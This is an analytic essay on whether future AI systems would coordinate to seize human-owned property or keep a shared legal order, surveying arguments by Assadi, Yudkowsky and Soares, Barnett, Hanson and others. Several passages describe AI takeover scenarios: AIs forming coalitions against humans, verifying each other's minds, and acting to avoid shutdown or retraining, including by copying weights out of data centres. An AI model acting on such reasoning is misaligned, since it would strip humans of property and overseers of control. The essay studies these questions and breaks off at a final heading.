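# Would AI systems unite against humans, or live with them under shared property law?

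## What is the disagreement, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to do nearly all the work in the economy and hold most of the military and political power, while humans still own land, shares and claims on the state such as pensions and government bonds. Writers on AI risk disagree about what would then happen to that property. On the united-side view, AIs with different goals would act together against humans as a group and take what humans own. On the shared-law view, the AIs would do better to keep a legal order that also protects human property. Both forecasts depend mainly on what would be in the AIs' interest, since the AIs may not care about humans at all.

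The disagreement concerns a world that Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, described in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Around the year 2100, AIs do basically all the work and humans live on the proceeds of what they own. AIs entered the human system of property by working alongside humans for a few decades, when they were better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Filan's guest, Guive Assadi, is one of the main defenders of the shared-law view and chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He accepted Filan's scenario and added that humans would own land, ordinary companies, firms that supply data or computing power, and even the companies that make AIs. They would not own the AIs themselves, which under his proposal earn wages and hold property of their own.

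A person who lives on property income in this way, without working, is a rentier, and the question is hard because it assumes that humans will be rentiers. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make a related case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that if AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, humans and AIs would both gain from many small trades and would have less reason to attack each other. As Assadi reads them, they expect AIs to go on hiring humans, for instance to maintain data centres, and an AI that robs its own workforce obviously harms itself. Assadi, like most others in the dispute, instead assumes that humans have no labour the AIs want to buy and that the AIs could run the economy without them.

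In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs would unite against humans. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AIs might need property rules. But they argue that two AIs can promise to leave each other's belongings alone without also declaring that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight for it. AIs may also be able to trust one another in ways humans cannot, for example by inspecting each other's minds. An AI could then rob humans and remain a reliable partner to other AIs, and the robbery would make all the AIs richer.

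On the shared-law view, AIs that seized human property would lose more in security than they gained, however much humans owned. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that once a coalition of AIs had taken everything from humans, each member would have to wonder whether it was next. AIs will differ in ability and newer ones will overtake older ones, so an AI that earns high wages today may later be idle and living on its savings, as the humans were. Even an AI that didn't fear for itself would suffer if the AIs it trades with stopped working and investing because they no longer trusted the law.

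### Property, coalitions and promises

Both camps use "property" to mean a rule that others enforce. A woman owns a house if her neighbours, the courts and the police treat it as hers and act against anyone who takes it. Her own strength matters little. The rule saves everyone trouble. Assadi remarks that without it, he would have to go from door to door every day looking for an empty house to sleep in. But because property depends on enforcement, human property is only as safe as the enforcers make it, and in the world under discussion most of the enforcers are AIs.

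Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent and without fair payment, by force or by changing the law. Soldiers can do it, but so can a legislature, by setting a land tax so high that human owners must give up their land. Class-based expropriation takes property from everyone in a category because they belong to it, in this case all humans. The definition doesn't cover bad bargains, such as when a clever sales campaign persuades a man to sell his farm to an AI for far too little. Many such sales could leave humans with almost nothing without anyone breaking the law, and neither AIs' fear of being expropriated next nor their respect for contracts would prevent this.

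A coordination problem arises when each agent's best act depends on what the others are expected to do. Drivers face one when choosing a side of the road, since either side works if everyone picks the same one. Agents often solve such problems by settling on a focal point (or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling), an option that each picks because each expects the others to pick it. Assadi describes secure property as a focal point that needs no mutual affection, shared values or balance of force. He lists three rival focal points: property for a single superintelligent AI alone, property only for agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, and property for AIs simply because they are AIs. He concedes that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to one of these.

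The agents who make such a move together form a coalition, which is any set of agents who act together for a purpose, whether or not they share goals. The united-side view therefore does not require AIs to be alike. An AI devoted to proving theorems and one devoted to building ships could both want the land under a human city and agree to split it.

Agreements of that sort run into the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot guarantee how it will act later. Suppose the AIs offer to let humans keep half their land if humans hand over their weapons and the power grid. Both sides might prefer this to a war, but nothing would make the AIs keep their promise after the handover, and humans who foresee this may refuse. A coalition of AIs can face the same problem, because its weaker members have to trust that the stronger ones won't turn on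 them after the humans. Assadi, drawing on bargaining theory, counts commitment problems as one of the two main obstacles to agreement that remain even between fully rational agents. The other is private information, since a party may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving away its advantage. If AIs could reliably read each other's intentions, both obstacles would shrink for them but remain for humans, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares care so much about the inspection of minds.

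A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. A misaligned AI would not necessarily be violent. Assadi points out that a paperclip maximiser could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Whether it would revolt instead depends on the risks and on how many paperclips a revolt would likely produce. The shared-law view also does not assume that developers will fail at alignment early on. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said he expects the first powerful AIs to be fairly easy to align. He sees property law as protection for later, when the values of their successors have drifted.

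Developers train a model once and can then run many copies of it. An instance is one running copy, and a model family is the set of AI systems descended from the same trained model. A world with four model families and a billion instances might contain four separate bargainers, a billion, or some number in between, depending on whether copies of a model pursue their own goals or a shared one.

### Three possible outcomes

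Under one law for all, courts and police protect human property on the same terms as AI property. This can work even if humans don't understand everything the AIs do. Assadi expects each party to take part in as much of the system as it can grasp, so humans would keep plain ownership and simple contracts while AIs used arrangements beyond human comprehension. Equal protection would still not keep everyone fed, because it protects what people own and a great many humans own very little. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University warns that when robots do all the jobs, human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate, and people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

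AIs could have a legal system that covers only AIs, in which they would keep contracts with one another but no court would hear a human's claim. A legal system can work well for its members without protecting anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the dodo. Humans had property law when they encountered dodos, but didn't apply it to them. So even if we were confident that AIs will need law, we still wouldn't know whom it would cover.

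In the third outcome, humans lose only part of what they had. This possibility came up in an exchange under *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), an essay by Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours bringing AIs into the legal system. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a peaceful settlement between humans and much stronger AIs might amount to extortion, with humans paying the AIs not to attack. Barnett replied that an economy full of AIs would produce so much more that humans could still have a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended the point.

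The middle case includes both humans who give up a tenth of their land and humans left with bare subsistence. It may not last. Byrnes argued that the terms would worsen as the AIs stood to lose less from war and humans had less to offer, until the AIs offered humans only a painless death. The comfortable retirement Barnett describes needs something to keep the terms from worsening, either a law that the AIs value for their own reasons or a human share too small to be worth another round of demands.

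### Why a single dominant AI is a different case

All of this assumes that there are several AIs and that none can win alone. An AI that could defeat all humans and other AIs would have no partners who could learn to distrust it, would not need others to work or invest, and could not be the next to have its property taken. Assadi fully accepts that an agent able to kill all humans by itself and rebuild industry within days has no practical reason to leave their property alone. Shared property law would not protect humans in that case, so defenders of the shared-law view have to argue that the case is improbable.

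Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a hard call" whether one AI will come to dominate. They say many AIs could also become one, either by jointly building a successor that represents their combined goals or by merging their minds to avoid wasteful competition. They define a single AI broadly, as any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as it grows, so a billion instances working toward the same end would count as one.

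Barnett rejects counting all copies of a model as one agent, at least as a starting assumption. In a January 2024 comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (Carlsmith 2024), he complained that stories of AI takeover switch between one copy of a model and all of them, as though the copies had already agreed to act together. Shared training does not settle whether they would. The dispute depends on whether one instance would mind if another robbed it or its partners. If it would not mind, having more instances does not make humans safer.

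### How the dispute developed

Assadi's essay cites Hanson's 2009 piece "Prefer Law to Values". Hanson had come from a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important to give future robots the right values, but he preferred robots that keep the law. He argued that choosing the robots of the far future is like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care most that the inhabitants respect property. His condition was that the robots use the same law with humans as among themselves, and much of the later argument has been about whether they would. In his 2016 essay, he repeated the comparison for a world run by computer emulations of human brains, and called it a "reasonable hope" that the emulations would leave retired humanity in peace.

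Carlsmith's January 2024 essay argued that Hanson takes too much for granted that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. Barnett defended Hanson in a comment under the essay, arguing that AIs are no more a natural coalition than clever people are, and that future struggles for power will probably divide along lines other than AI versus human. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicted that misaligned AIs would seek legal rights and work within existing institutions. His December essay went further and proposed granting them such rights. Byrnes replied that AIs that do not care about humans could all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property, and that very competent AIs would manage to agree.

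The next round of the debate followed "The Problem", an introduction to the dangers of AI by a group from MIRI (*Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, 2025). In a 2025 thread about it on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that competing AI firms would keep property rights because theft and murder destroy more than they yield. Others replied that a coalition could easily form along the line between AIs and humans, and that societies with firm property law had kept slaves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement, also from 2025, that the law would leave humans out. Assadi published his essay in late 2025 and defended it on AXRP in February 2026 against Filan, who doubted that the usual reasons for respecting property extend to owners who produce nothing.

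## Why might AIs with different goals unite against humans?

Most goals that an AI smarter than humans could have would be very bad for humans, according to *The problem* (2025), the MIRI introduction by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues. If that is right, AIs with many different goals would gain from taking human property, but wanting the same property doesn't by itself make them allies. An AI that helps a group strong enough to rob humans has to consider whether the group might rob it next.

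An AI that helps take humans' wealth may gain a share of it but also raise its own risk of later losing everything. Suppose humans own 2% of all wealth, and a coalition of AIs takes it and divides it in proportion to what each member already has. Each member becomes about 2% richer, so joining lowers a member's expected wealth if it raises that risk by more than two percentage points. If humans owned half of all wealth, each member would double its holdings and could accept an added risk of up to 50 percentage points. In general, if h is the human share and p the added risk, joining multiplies a member's expected wealth by (1 − p)/(1 − h), which is more than 1 only when p is smaller than h. Including the cost of the fight and the trade lost afterwards would lower the limit on p.

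Most arguments that AIs would unite against humans are reasons to think p would be tiny. They differ widely in what they require of the AIs.

### A visible line around the victims

AIs and humans are easy to tell apart. In the forum debate about *The problem*, people who thought this would doom human property accepted that general theft makes almost everyone poorer. But a rule that forbids theft within a group and allows it against outsiders harms the members much less. To keep such a rule, the group needs enough force and a marker (a hard-to-fake trait that shows who belongs), both of which American slaveholders had.

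The argument doesn't require AIs to read each other's minds or keep promises better than humans do, since humans have united against other humans on the basis of skin colour. Being human is in one way a better marker than skin colour, because AIs and humans don't marry or have children together. An AI will not become human, even if it becomes slow, outdated and idle, so a rule that only humans may lose their property threatens no AI. A rule that idle owners may lose their property would threaten every AI that expects newer models to overtake it.

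The same robbery fits both rules. An AI watching it would see that the victims were human, and also that they were idle, weak and slow to understand contracts. It would have to guess which of these traits explained why they lost their property, and what the other AIs had guessed. The marker argument works if they all settle on "human", but fails if enough of them settle on "useless", and the visible line itself doesn't determine which they would choose.

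The line between humans and AIs may also blur. In the AXRP interview, Filan said he would count a digital emulation of a human as a human, and Assadi thought it plausible that people could keep modifying themselves and stay economically useful for a very long time. A coalition of AIs would have to decide whether to treat such beings as human, and each decision would remind its members that somebody has the power to move the line.

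Defenders of the shared-law view answer that alliances often form between groups with obvious differences, and against groups that are much alike. In the First World War, Germans and Britons were very similar but fought on opposite sides, Germany allied with the Ottoman Empire and Britain with Japan. Assadi argues that most divisions between groups, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and that most wars don't aim at extermination. Those that do, he says, typically come from irrational ideology, or from one side carrying out a threat it made as a deterrent so that it stays credible. He sees no reason why the second kind of war should be between all AIs and all humans when it could as easily be between two mixed groups of humans and AIs. On AXRP he predicted that there would be many states with different balances of humans and AIs, that wars and revolutions would continue, and that some people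 would lose their property. He did not rule out that AIs might develop their own nationalist ideologies. Filan suggested that these might even form around a single model, such as Anthropic's Claude.

The history shows that a visible difference between two groups is not enough to unite one against the other. But Germany wanted the Ottomans as allies because they had an army and controlled the straits to the Black Sea. In a war between AIs around 2100, a human ally would have no useful strength to offer, only land and money that the AI could simply take. Alliances with AIs protect humans only while humans make good allies, and the shared-law view has to cover a longer period than that.

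A second reply compares AIs with lawyers. Lawyers write the contracts that everyone else depends on, in language their clients barely follow. Prosecutors and defence lawyers meet again and again, while each defendant passes through once. Lawyers could in principle draft a legal order that gave them everything, but instead they charge high fees and restrict who may practise, which is safer and much easier to organise. Their restraint is weak evidence about AIs, which might outnumber humans by millions to one, think faster and command the police. The comparison does suggest that skilled insiders who can't use force take a steady share from outsiders. For humans living among AIs, that would mean the partial loss described earlier, perhaps through fees and rules that no single human could effectively contest.

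### Who counts as an owner?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that other AIs would not regard taking human property as theft. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't refuse to do business with him for fear that he would steal from you, because neither of you thinks of the hen as an owner. They expect AIs to think of humans in the same way, and all to prefer this to a "joint hallucination" in which slow primates control almost everything on Earth. Human law protects some animals, such as pets, but only as far as human values and tastes happen to favour them.

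This would bring p down without any superhuman skill, since farmers already do it with hens. But hens don't have property rights. Humans in the world at issue would have deeds, bank accounts and contracts, many of them signed with AIs. An AI that seized a human's house would be breaking a rule that courts had recently applied and that other AIs relied on for their own houses. Those AIs would see that it was willing to break that rule. The hen comparison describes a world in which humans have already lost their legal standing, but it doesn't explain how they would lose it.

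In a second story from Yudkowsky and Soares, somebody founds a city where, on the first day, mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The law says that the human inhabitants must obey the mice, that the mice own most of the property, and that everyone must use it for the mice's benefit. The mice are ordinary and do not think like people. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power and the mice with little or none, though nobody could say when this would happen or what form of government would follow. They base this forecast only on how far out of balance the starting arrangement is, and they add that no prediction of this kind is certain.

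The story gives good reason to think that legal title without power tends not to last, but it less clearly describes the future Assadi has in mind. He expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. Humans would own most property only at the start, and AIs would buy it from them. By the time AIs were strong enough to take the rest, the human share might be small. In the calculation above, the smaller that share is, the less risk of being robbed next it takes to make the robbery a bad bargain for an AI. Humans, unlike the mice, can also sell a building, hire a lawyer or complain when somebody moves the board, though perhaps not very well against an AI that, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, sees them as little more than statues.

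AIs that shut humans out of the law might still recognise one another's property, much as countries respect one another's borders partly to avoid war. The best reply is that the AIs would already own shares in the same companies as humans, lend money to humans and rent land from them. To take the humans' property, the AIs would have to agree on who gets each asset, what happens to the loans, and who compensates an AI whose best customers have lost everything. They could avoid that dispute by keeping existing property rights. How much this helps depends on how hard the dispute would be for AIs to settle, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be easy.

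### Mind inspection and jointly built enforcers

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might inspect each other's minds when making a deal, whereas people who divide up loot have to rely on reputation, hostages and threats. Suppose two AIs want to split a coastline. The first studies how the second makes decisions and confirms that it will keep to the split as long as the first does. The second does the same with the first. If the inspection is reliable, neither can gain by planning to cheat, because the other would see the plan and refuse the deal.

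The same check could cover a promise never to rob any member of the coalition, including members that have fallen behind. This possibility is the coordination argument's strongest objection to the shared-law view. An AI that could verify such a promise in all its partners would have no reason to fear being robbed next, and p would fall close to zero however many other AIs there were.

If AI minds prove too hard to read, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could redesign themselves to be readable, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent their interests. They admit that this might seem like a lot of hassle, but think the benefits of guaranteed trust would be enormous. Humans could not join in such a project, because they would lack the skill to propose a safe design of their own or to tell an AI's honest proposal from a swindle.

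Unlike the marker and the hen, this argument depends on superhuman coordination, which Assadi disputes. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than software whose behaviour one can prove. AIs could show each other their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, but he doubts that this gives them a clear advantage over humans, who can scan brains. But on AXRP, when Filan pointed out that developers can log an AI's training data, know its training settings and look at all of its neurons, Assadi readily agreed that the study of AIs' inner workings is ahead of human neuroscience. His point about opacity also doesn't address the suggestion that AIs would rebuild themselves so that others could read them.

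Assadi has a stronger reply to the idea of a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot. One party could hide a back door in it during construction, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to design or inspect it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this weakness in humans, but many AIs would share it. An AI built in 2060 might be no more able than a human lawyer to check an enforcer designed by an AI built in 2090. The weaker AIs would then have good reason to prefer the old courts. Assadi also argues that a rule giving property only to expert coordinators is harder to settle on when AIs differ widely in coordination skill. Copies of one model, however, might trust each other without an enforcer.

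On AXRP, Filan argued that there might be another leap in coordination as large as the one that separated humans from other animals. He said it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every important method of coordinating. His clearest example of a new one was accurately simulating someone else's mind. Assadi agreed that this would be valuable, and said that before starting a business with someone he would gladly run a simulation of them through a thousand scenarios to see whether they committed fraud. But he thought that humans might be able to use such simulations too. He also thought that if only some AIs made the leap, the others would be frightened, and the AIs that had made it would still have to worry about the next one. Filan agreed that there was unlikely to be exactly one leap left, but said that at some point there would be no more to make.

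Assadi also gives an example in which a huge gap in skill does no harm. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people using legal contrivances and internal software that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't have, and Assadi added on AXRP that the man might not understand them even after ten years of lessons. Yet Amazon leaves his cart alone. Assadi attaches the condition that both sides started out in the same system of property. He doesn't mention that the example also depends on Amazon having no soldiers, and on the seller being protected by a state that could easily defeat Amazon. The example therefore shows that a gap in skill need not lead to robbery when somebody stronger than both parties enforces the law. If AIs held most of the military power, the party in Amazon's position would more or less be the state.

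Assadi claims only that coordination problems will not disappear entirely, and that robbing humans will count against AIs as long as they judge each other's future conduct partly by past conduct. That seems right, but by the earlier calculation, some leftover distrust is not always enough to deter robbery. AIs would need only fairly good inspection to make a robbery worthwhile if humans held half of all wealth, but nearly perfect inspection if humans held 1%.

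### Ants, mosquitoes and pigs

Assadi's examples mostly compare humans with other humans. On AXRP, Filan objected that humans might be to AIs as tigers are to humans. People take tigers' land when they can make better use of it, put them in cages, and don't worry much about the precedent. Assadi answered that humans don't trade with animals because they can't make an animal understand an offer. He borrowed an example from Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, who has argued that people would find plenty of work for ants, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they could talk to them. Even mosquitoes might accept fake blood in exchange for leaving people alone. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so on this account they don't face the barrier that prevents humans from trading with ants.

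But the ants in this example get paid because they clean pipes. The example therefore supports Salib and Goldstein, who expect AIs to keep hiring humans, better than it supports Assadi, in whose scenario humans do no work that AIs want. A closer comparison for Assadi would be an ant that speaks perfect English, owns a meadow and does nothing useful. It could explain its claim to a developer, but whether the developer respected the claim would depend on the consequences of ignoring it. The mosquitoes fit his scenario better than the pipe-cleaning ants do, since people would be paying them to stop being a nuisance. Language would let the mosquitoes bargain, but their bargaining power would come from the harm they can do. If spraying cost less than fake blood, most people would presumably spray.

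Filan doubted even the point about language. He suggested that a much smarter AI might see humans as creatures that have only joint-stock companies and are very slow to grasp anything better, just as humans see ants as having no idea of a wage. Assadi returned to the example of the ice-cream seller, who takes part in the simpler arrangements he does understand.

Filan then raised the case of pigs, which can't follow a contract but in some sense understand "don't kill me", and which humans kill anyway. Assadi first replied that reciprocity is missing, because animals don't observe a rule against killing either. Cattle and horses sometimes kill people, and chickens refrain only because they are too weak. Filan said that this was the wrong sort of reciprocity. In Assadi's argument, AIs spare weaker humans so that still stronger AIs will spare them in turn, regardless of how the humans treat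 one another. By the same reasoning, humans should spare pigs so that AIs will one day spare humans, but humans don't spare pigs.

Assadi offered two differences. The first is that humans want pigs in particular, because pigs are good to eat, while a paperclip maximiser would have no special use for human bodies and could find nearly all the matter it wanted elsewhere. That helps explain why AIs might not kill humans for their atoms, but they might well want the farmland and power stations that humans need to live. The second difference, which matters more, is that most people have never considered that something stronger than them might one day look at how they treated the weak, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. Filan's impression, however, was that people who work on AI risk, who have certainly thought about stronger successors, are more often vegetarian than the general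 public but still mostly eat meat.

That is an impression about a small group, and an AI would not notice one person's diet as a precedent. Still, it is about the only evidence in the exchange on whether foresight alone leads the strong to treat the weak well, and it is discouraging for the shared-law view. The pig example is weaker evidence about property, because no pig has ever owned anything under a law that humans also relied on, so eating one doesn't cast doubt on anyone's ownership. On Filan's original question, weakness seems to be at least as large a barrier as language. If animals could talk, those with something to offer would get better terms, but talking would do much less for those that could neither work nor fight back.

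### Humans as a common threat

Humans own things that AIs want, and they can switch AIs off, retrain them, or build new ones to replace them. On AXRP, Filan thought that if early AIs wanted to kill humans, the main reason would probably be that humans might stop them or create rivals with other goals. A paperclip maximiser and an AI devoted to poetry would have no other aim in common, but both could be worse off if a laboratory released a stronger system that cared about neither paperclips nor poetry. Barnett expects unaligned AIs under human control to seek autonomy by asking for legal rights or by copying their weights to computers outside the data centre. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and AIs each do best to disempower the other permanently, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both.

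AIs wouldn't need to inspect each other's minds or trust each other to see that they share an interest in not being shut down. This interest also visibly divides them from humans, because everyone who can shut an AI down is human. A shared grievance over their lack of rights could sharpen that division.

Even a modest threat from humans can give AIs more reason to rob them than all the wealth humans own. Suppose again that humans own 2% of all wealth, and that leaving them in control of the switch gives each AI a 5% chance of losing everything. Without that danger, an AI could accept an added risk of only 2% from its partners in the robbery. If the robbery would remove the danger, it could accept almost 7%.

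Two replies seem strong. The first is that AIs that feared being switched off could remove the threat by taking control of the data centres and chip factories, and leave houses and pensions alone. A victorious army may likewise disarm a country without emptying its banks. But a coalition far stronger than humans might find it simpler to get rid of them than to watch them forever. Assadi gave the second reply when Filan raised the danger, saying that property rights change what AIs have to fear. However, he said that if humans were going around killing AIs, he would not be at all optimistic about what happened to the humans.

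Timing weakens the argument further. Humans are most dangerous to AIs early on, when they run the data centres and write the training plans, but they are also hardest to rob then. Once AIs do all the work, including designing new AIs, most new rivals would come from other AIs, so a coalition against humans would do little to stop them. Humans could still create rivals through ownership, however. Assadi expects them to keep shares in the companies that make AIs, and shareholders who do none of the technical work can still vote to pay for a new model. Existing AIs would therefore fear those shares more than any amount of human-owned farmland.

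## Why might AIs uphold laws that protect human property?

On the shared-law view, an AI can get most of what it wants by working and buying, while taking things by force uses up resources and may fail. AIs that expect to become obsolete also have reason to fear a precedent for taking property from those who no longer work. And since the law that AIs inherit already covers humans, AIs could remove humans from it only by coordinating. Some of these reasons protect only humans whose work the AIs still want, and only a few extend to humans who own property but don't work.

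### Earning and buying

Barnett points out that an AI might try to do what a person wants because it shares the person's values or because the person is paying it. Shared values are hard to achieve, since even a small mismatch could end badly if a very capable AI pursued its own values to the extreme. Designers have much less to get right if the AI works for pay. In Barnett's example, a human hires a paperclip maximiser, which does the job well and spends its wages on paperclips. Both are better off, even though the AI doesn't care about its employer.

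Barnett adds that an AI skilled enough to seize power would usually be skilled enough to earn a fortune, and so would have no more need to steal than Jeff Bezos has to rob a minimum-wage worker. But this assumes that AIs can earn high wages. One critic replied that anyone could train a rival AI to do the same job, and that copies of a single model might bid the wage down to what it costs to run them. Barnett answered that human workers face competition too, and that this generally gives them no strong reason to kill or steal. But most human workers have something to lose, while an AI whose wage covered only its electricity and chips would own almost nothing and so would lose little if property law collapsed.

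The AI's goal must also be something that money can buy. Assadi accepts that humans probably couldn't negotiate with an AI that has the aims of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. On AXRP, Filan said the argument assumes that AIs don't specifically hate humans. An AI with random goals would be unlikely to hate them, but Filan wondered whether training AIs to think about human values all the time might make hatred more likely. Assadi didn't believe it would, though he didn't think the idea was crazy.

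AIs that only earn and buy could still end up with most of what humans own. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away all their property. Even without trickery, people who live off their capital can fall behind. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans in an AI economy with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, just when factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force, even in countries where nobody took their land by violence. Much of the growth went to new firms that started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits, so aristocrats could not easily buy a share of it.

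A reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and others replied that this counts only the families that survived. The dispute matters less than it might seem for humans in 2100, because a family can keep all its property and live well while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. A smaller share would make AIs less tempted to rob humans, since the gain would justify less risk, but it would also leave humans with less influence over the law.

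### The cost of force

Barnett's second argument is that war destroys things the winner could have used, and that the side that starts it may lose. An AI that attempted a coup and failed could face deletion or legal penalties. Even planning a coup is dangerous, since somebody may expose the plan, and each ally the AI recruits makes exposure more likely. Suppose every recruit has an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away. With ten recruits, the chance of exposure is about 10%, and with a hundred it is about 63%. AIs that could inspect each other's minds might reduce the risk per recruit to far below 1%, but a coalition large enough to defeat all the other AIs and humans would need many recruits.

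Barnett says that humans' weakness makes them easy to defeat, but also means that AIs would achieve little by defeating them, because humans are no threat to the AIs' position.

Critics answer that the damage from a war has to be compared with what the winner gains. An AI might be able to build Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that capture most of a star's light. If rebuilding after a war on Earth delayed it by fifty years, that would hardly matter compared with billions of years of a star's output.

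This is a strong point if humans block AIs from expanding into space. But if nobody owns the rest of the solar system, AIs can build there without robbing anyone, and a war against humans would win them only the Earth. So how much AIs would gain from fighting depends heavily on how much the law awards to humans. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) forecast that after full automation, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably own all the galaxies. They assume that human property rights will hold. In *Dos Capital*, a reply from the same week, Zvi Mowshowitz calls that assumption unwise and quotes Yudkowsky, who thought a superintelligent AI would respect a human title deed no more than the sea would respect a handwritten claim of ownership. Mowshowitz also expects that if humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough legally,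 AIs would at some point coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. By that reasoning, humans would be safer with a modest claim than if they owned galaxies.

When Barnett sketched his argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%. He thought a takeover might be significantly more likely in the very long run, and was content to leave that problem to smarter descendants. His argument therefore applies better to the years in which AIs gain power than to a later period in which humans might live on income from their property.

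Humans could make a war more damaging to AIs by fighting back. Assadi mentioned on AXRP that insurgents often do a lot of damage to an enemy they can't beat, and that humans might blow up things the AIs want. Filan agreed that valuable machinery gives a weak enemy more to destroy, but thought the AIs might be much better at guarding it. Assadi put little weight on the point.

None of this protects humans if the AIs can take their property without a war or a secret plot. Suppose eight trillion working AIs share a political system with eight billion idle humans. One critic of the shared-law view suggested that the AIs could vote for taxes on land, or even on atoms, that no human could pay. A flat with room for several hundred server racks would become too expensive to live in. A defender of property rights replied that humans could hold shares that grow faster than the tax, and that others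 could later use the same kind of tax against the AIs who voted for it. Shares would help little if the same voters could tax them too. The second reply is more important because it gives the AIs a reason of their own to vote against the tax.

### Humans who work and humans who only own

An AI that employs a human has a reason not to rob him, since a worker who loses his house and savings is likely to stop working. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson tied this reason to the period when robots are not vastly more capable than humans. He argued that people in that period should want robots to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make productive partners. His comparison with choosing a country to retire to applies only later, once robots are vastly more capable.

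How long the first period lasts depends on what humans can still sell. *AI Rights for Human Safety* says that AIs' long-term interest in trading with humans depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. A worker has an absolute advantage if he produces more than others can in the same time, and a comparative advantage if he gives up less of something else to do it. Suppose an AI can design a hundred circuits or cook ten meals in an hour, while a human can design one circuit or cook five meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten circuits for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only a fifth of a circuit. If they trade at one circuit per meal, the human gets five circuits for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gives up one circuit per meal instead of ten.

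The example works because the AI's time is scarce. If the AI can start another copy of itself for less than the human's food costs, it will have the copy cook instead. The human could then undercut the copy only by accepting a wage too low to live on. Zvi thinks economists often miss this case because they assume humans will remain useful for something.

After that point, AIs no longer have the direct reason to uphold human property rights. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces human labour will reduce society's incentives to care about humans. Assadi's main historical evidence is the collapse of Russian output under War Communism. It doesn't settle what happens once humans are no longer useful, because the peasants and workers whom the Bolsheviks dispossessed also produced the food and steel. Filan argued to Assadi that property rights are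 useful because agents with useful things to do can't do them without such rights, and that by 2100 humans would have nothing useful to do. Assadi's argument therefore protects humans only if AIs believe that robbing humans would endanger the AIs themselves.

### Why the other 49 states leave Alaska alone

Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't take Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The law forbids it, but the other 49 states could amend the Constitution to withdraw all rights from Alaskans, and Alaska would certainly lose a civil war. Assadi accepts that other Americans' care for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the biggest reason is that everyone else would realise they might be next. They would fear for their own property, and there would be less to buy, because people who expect to lose what they build stop working. On AXRP,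 he gave the example of a restaurant owner who doesn't bother to clean the floors because he thinks he may lose the place tomorrow.

Filan had two doubts. Alaskans own a lot of guns, so anyone conquering them would suffer some losses. He also felt he was in much the same position as an Alaskan, and did not think a superhuman AI would feel that way about a human who produced nothing. This second doubt seems more serious. If Alaska were robbed, people in Wyoming, another small state with a lot of mineral wealth, would learn a good deal about their own prospects. An AI would learn less from seeing humans robbed if it thought of itself as a very different kind of owner.

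The sum at stake is also small, since a trillion dollars shared among some 340 million Americans comes to a single payment of about $3,000 each. Even slight fear of the consequences would be enough to outweigh that gain, so Alaska's safety is weak evidence about a case where the victims own half of everything. Assadi himself described the example on AXRP as a hypothetical and not as evidence, but it does illustrate how a majority strong enough to rob a minority may have selfish reasons not to.

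Assadi also recalls Martin Niemöller's poem, in which the speaker stays silent while the authorities come for one group after another. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed the regime would not go that far, and AIs could make the same mistake if they expected a robbery to stop at humans. But most German Christians had no recent Jewish ancestors, and many of them kept supporting the regime. Robbing one group frightens those who think they resemble the victims, so AIs would have to see some likeness between themselves and idle humans to feel threatened.

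### AIs that expect to become obsolete

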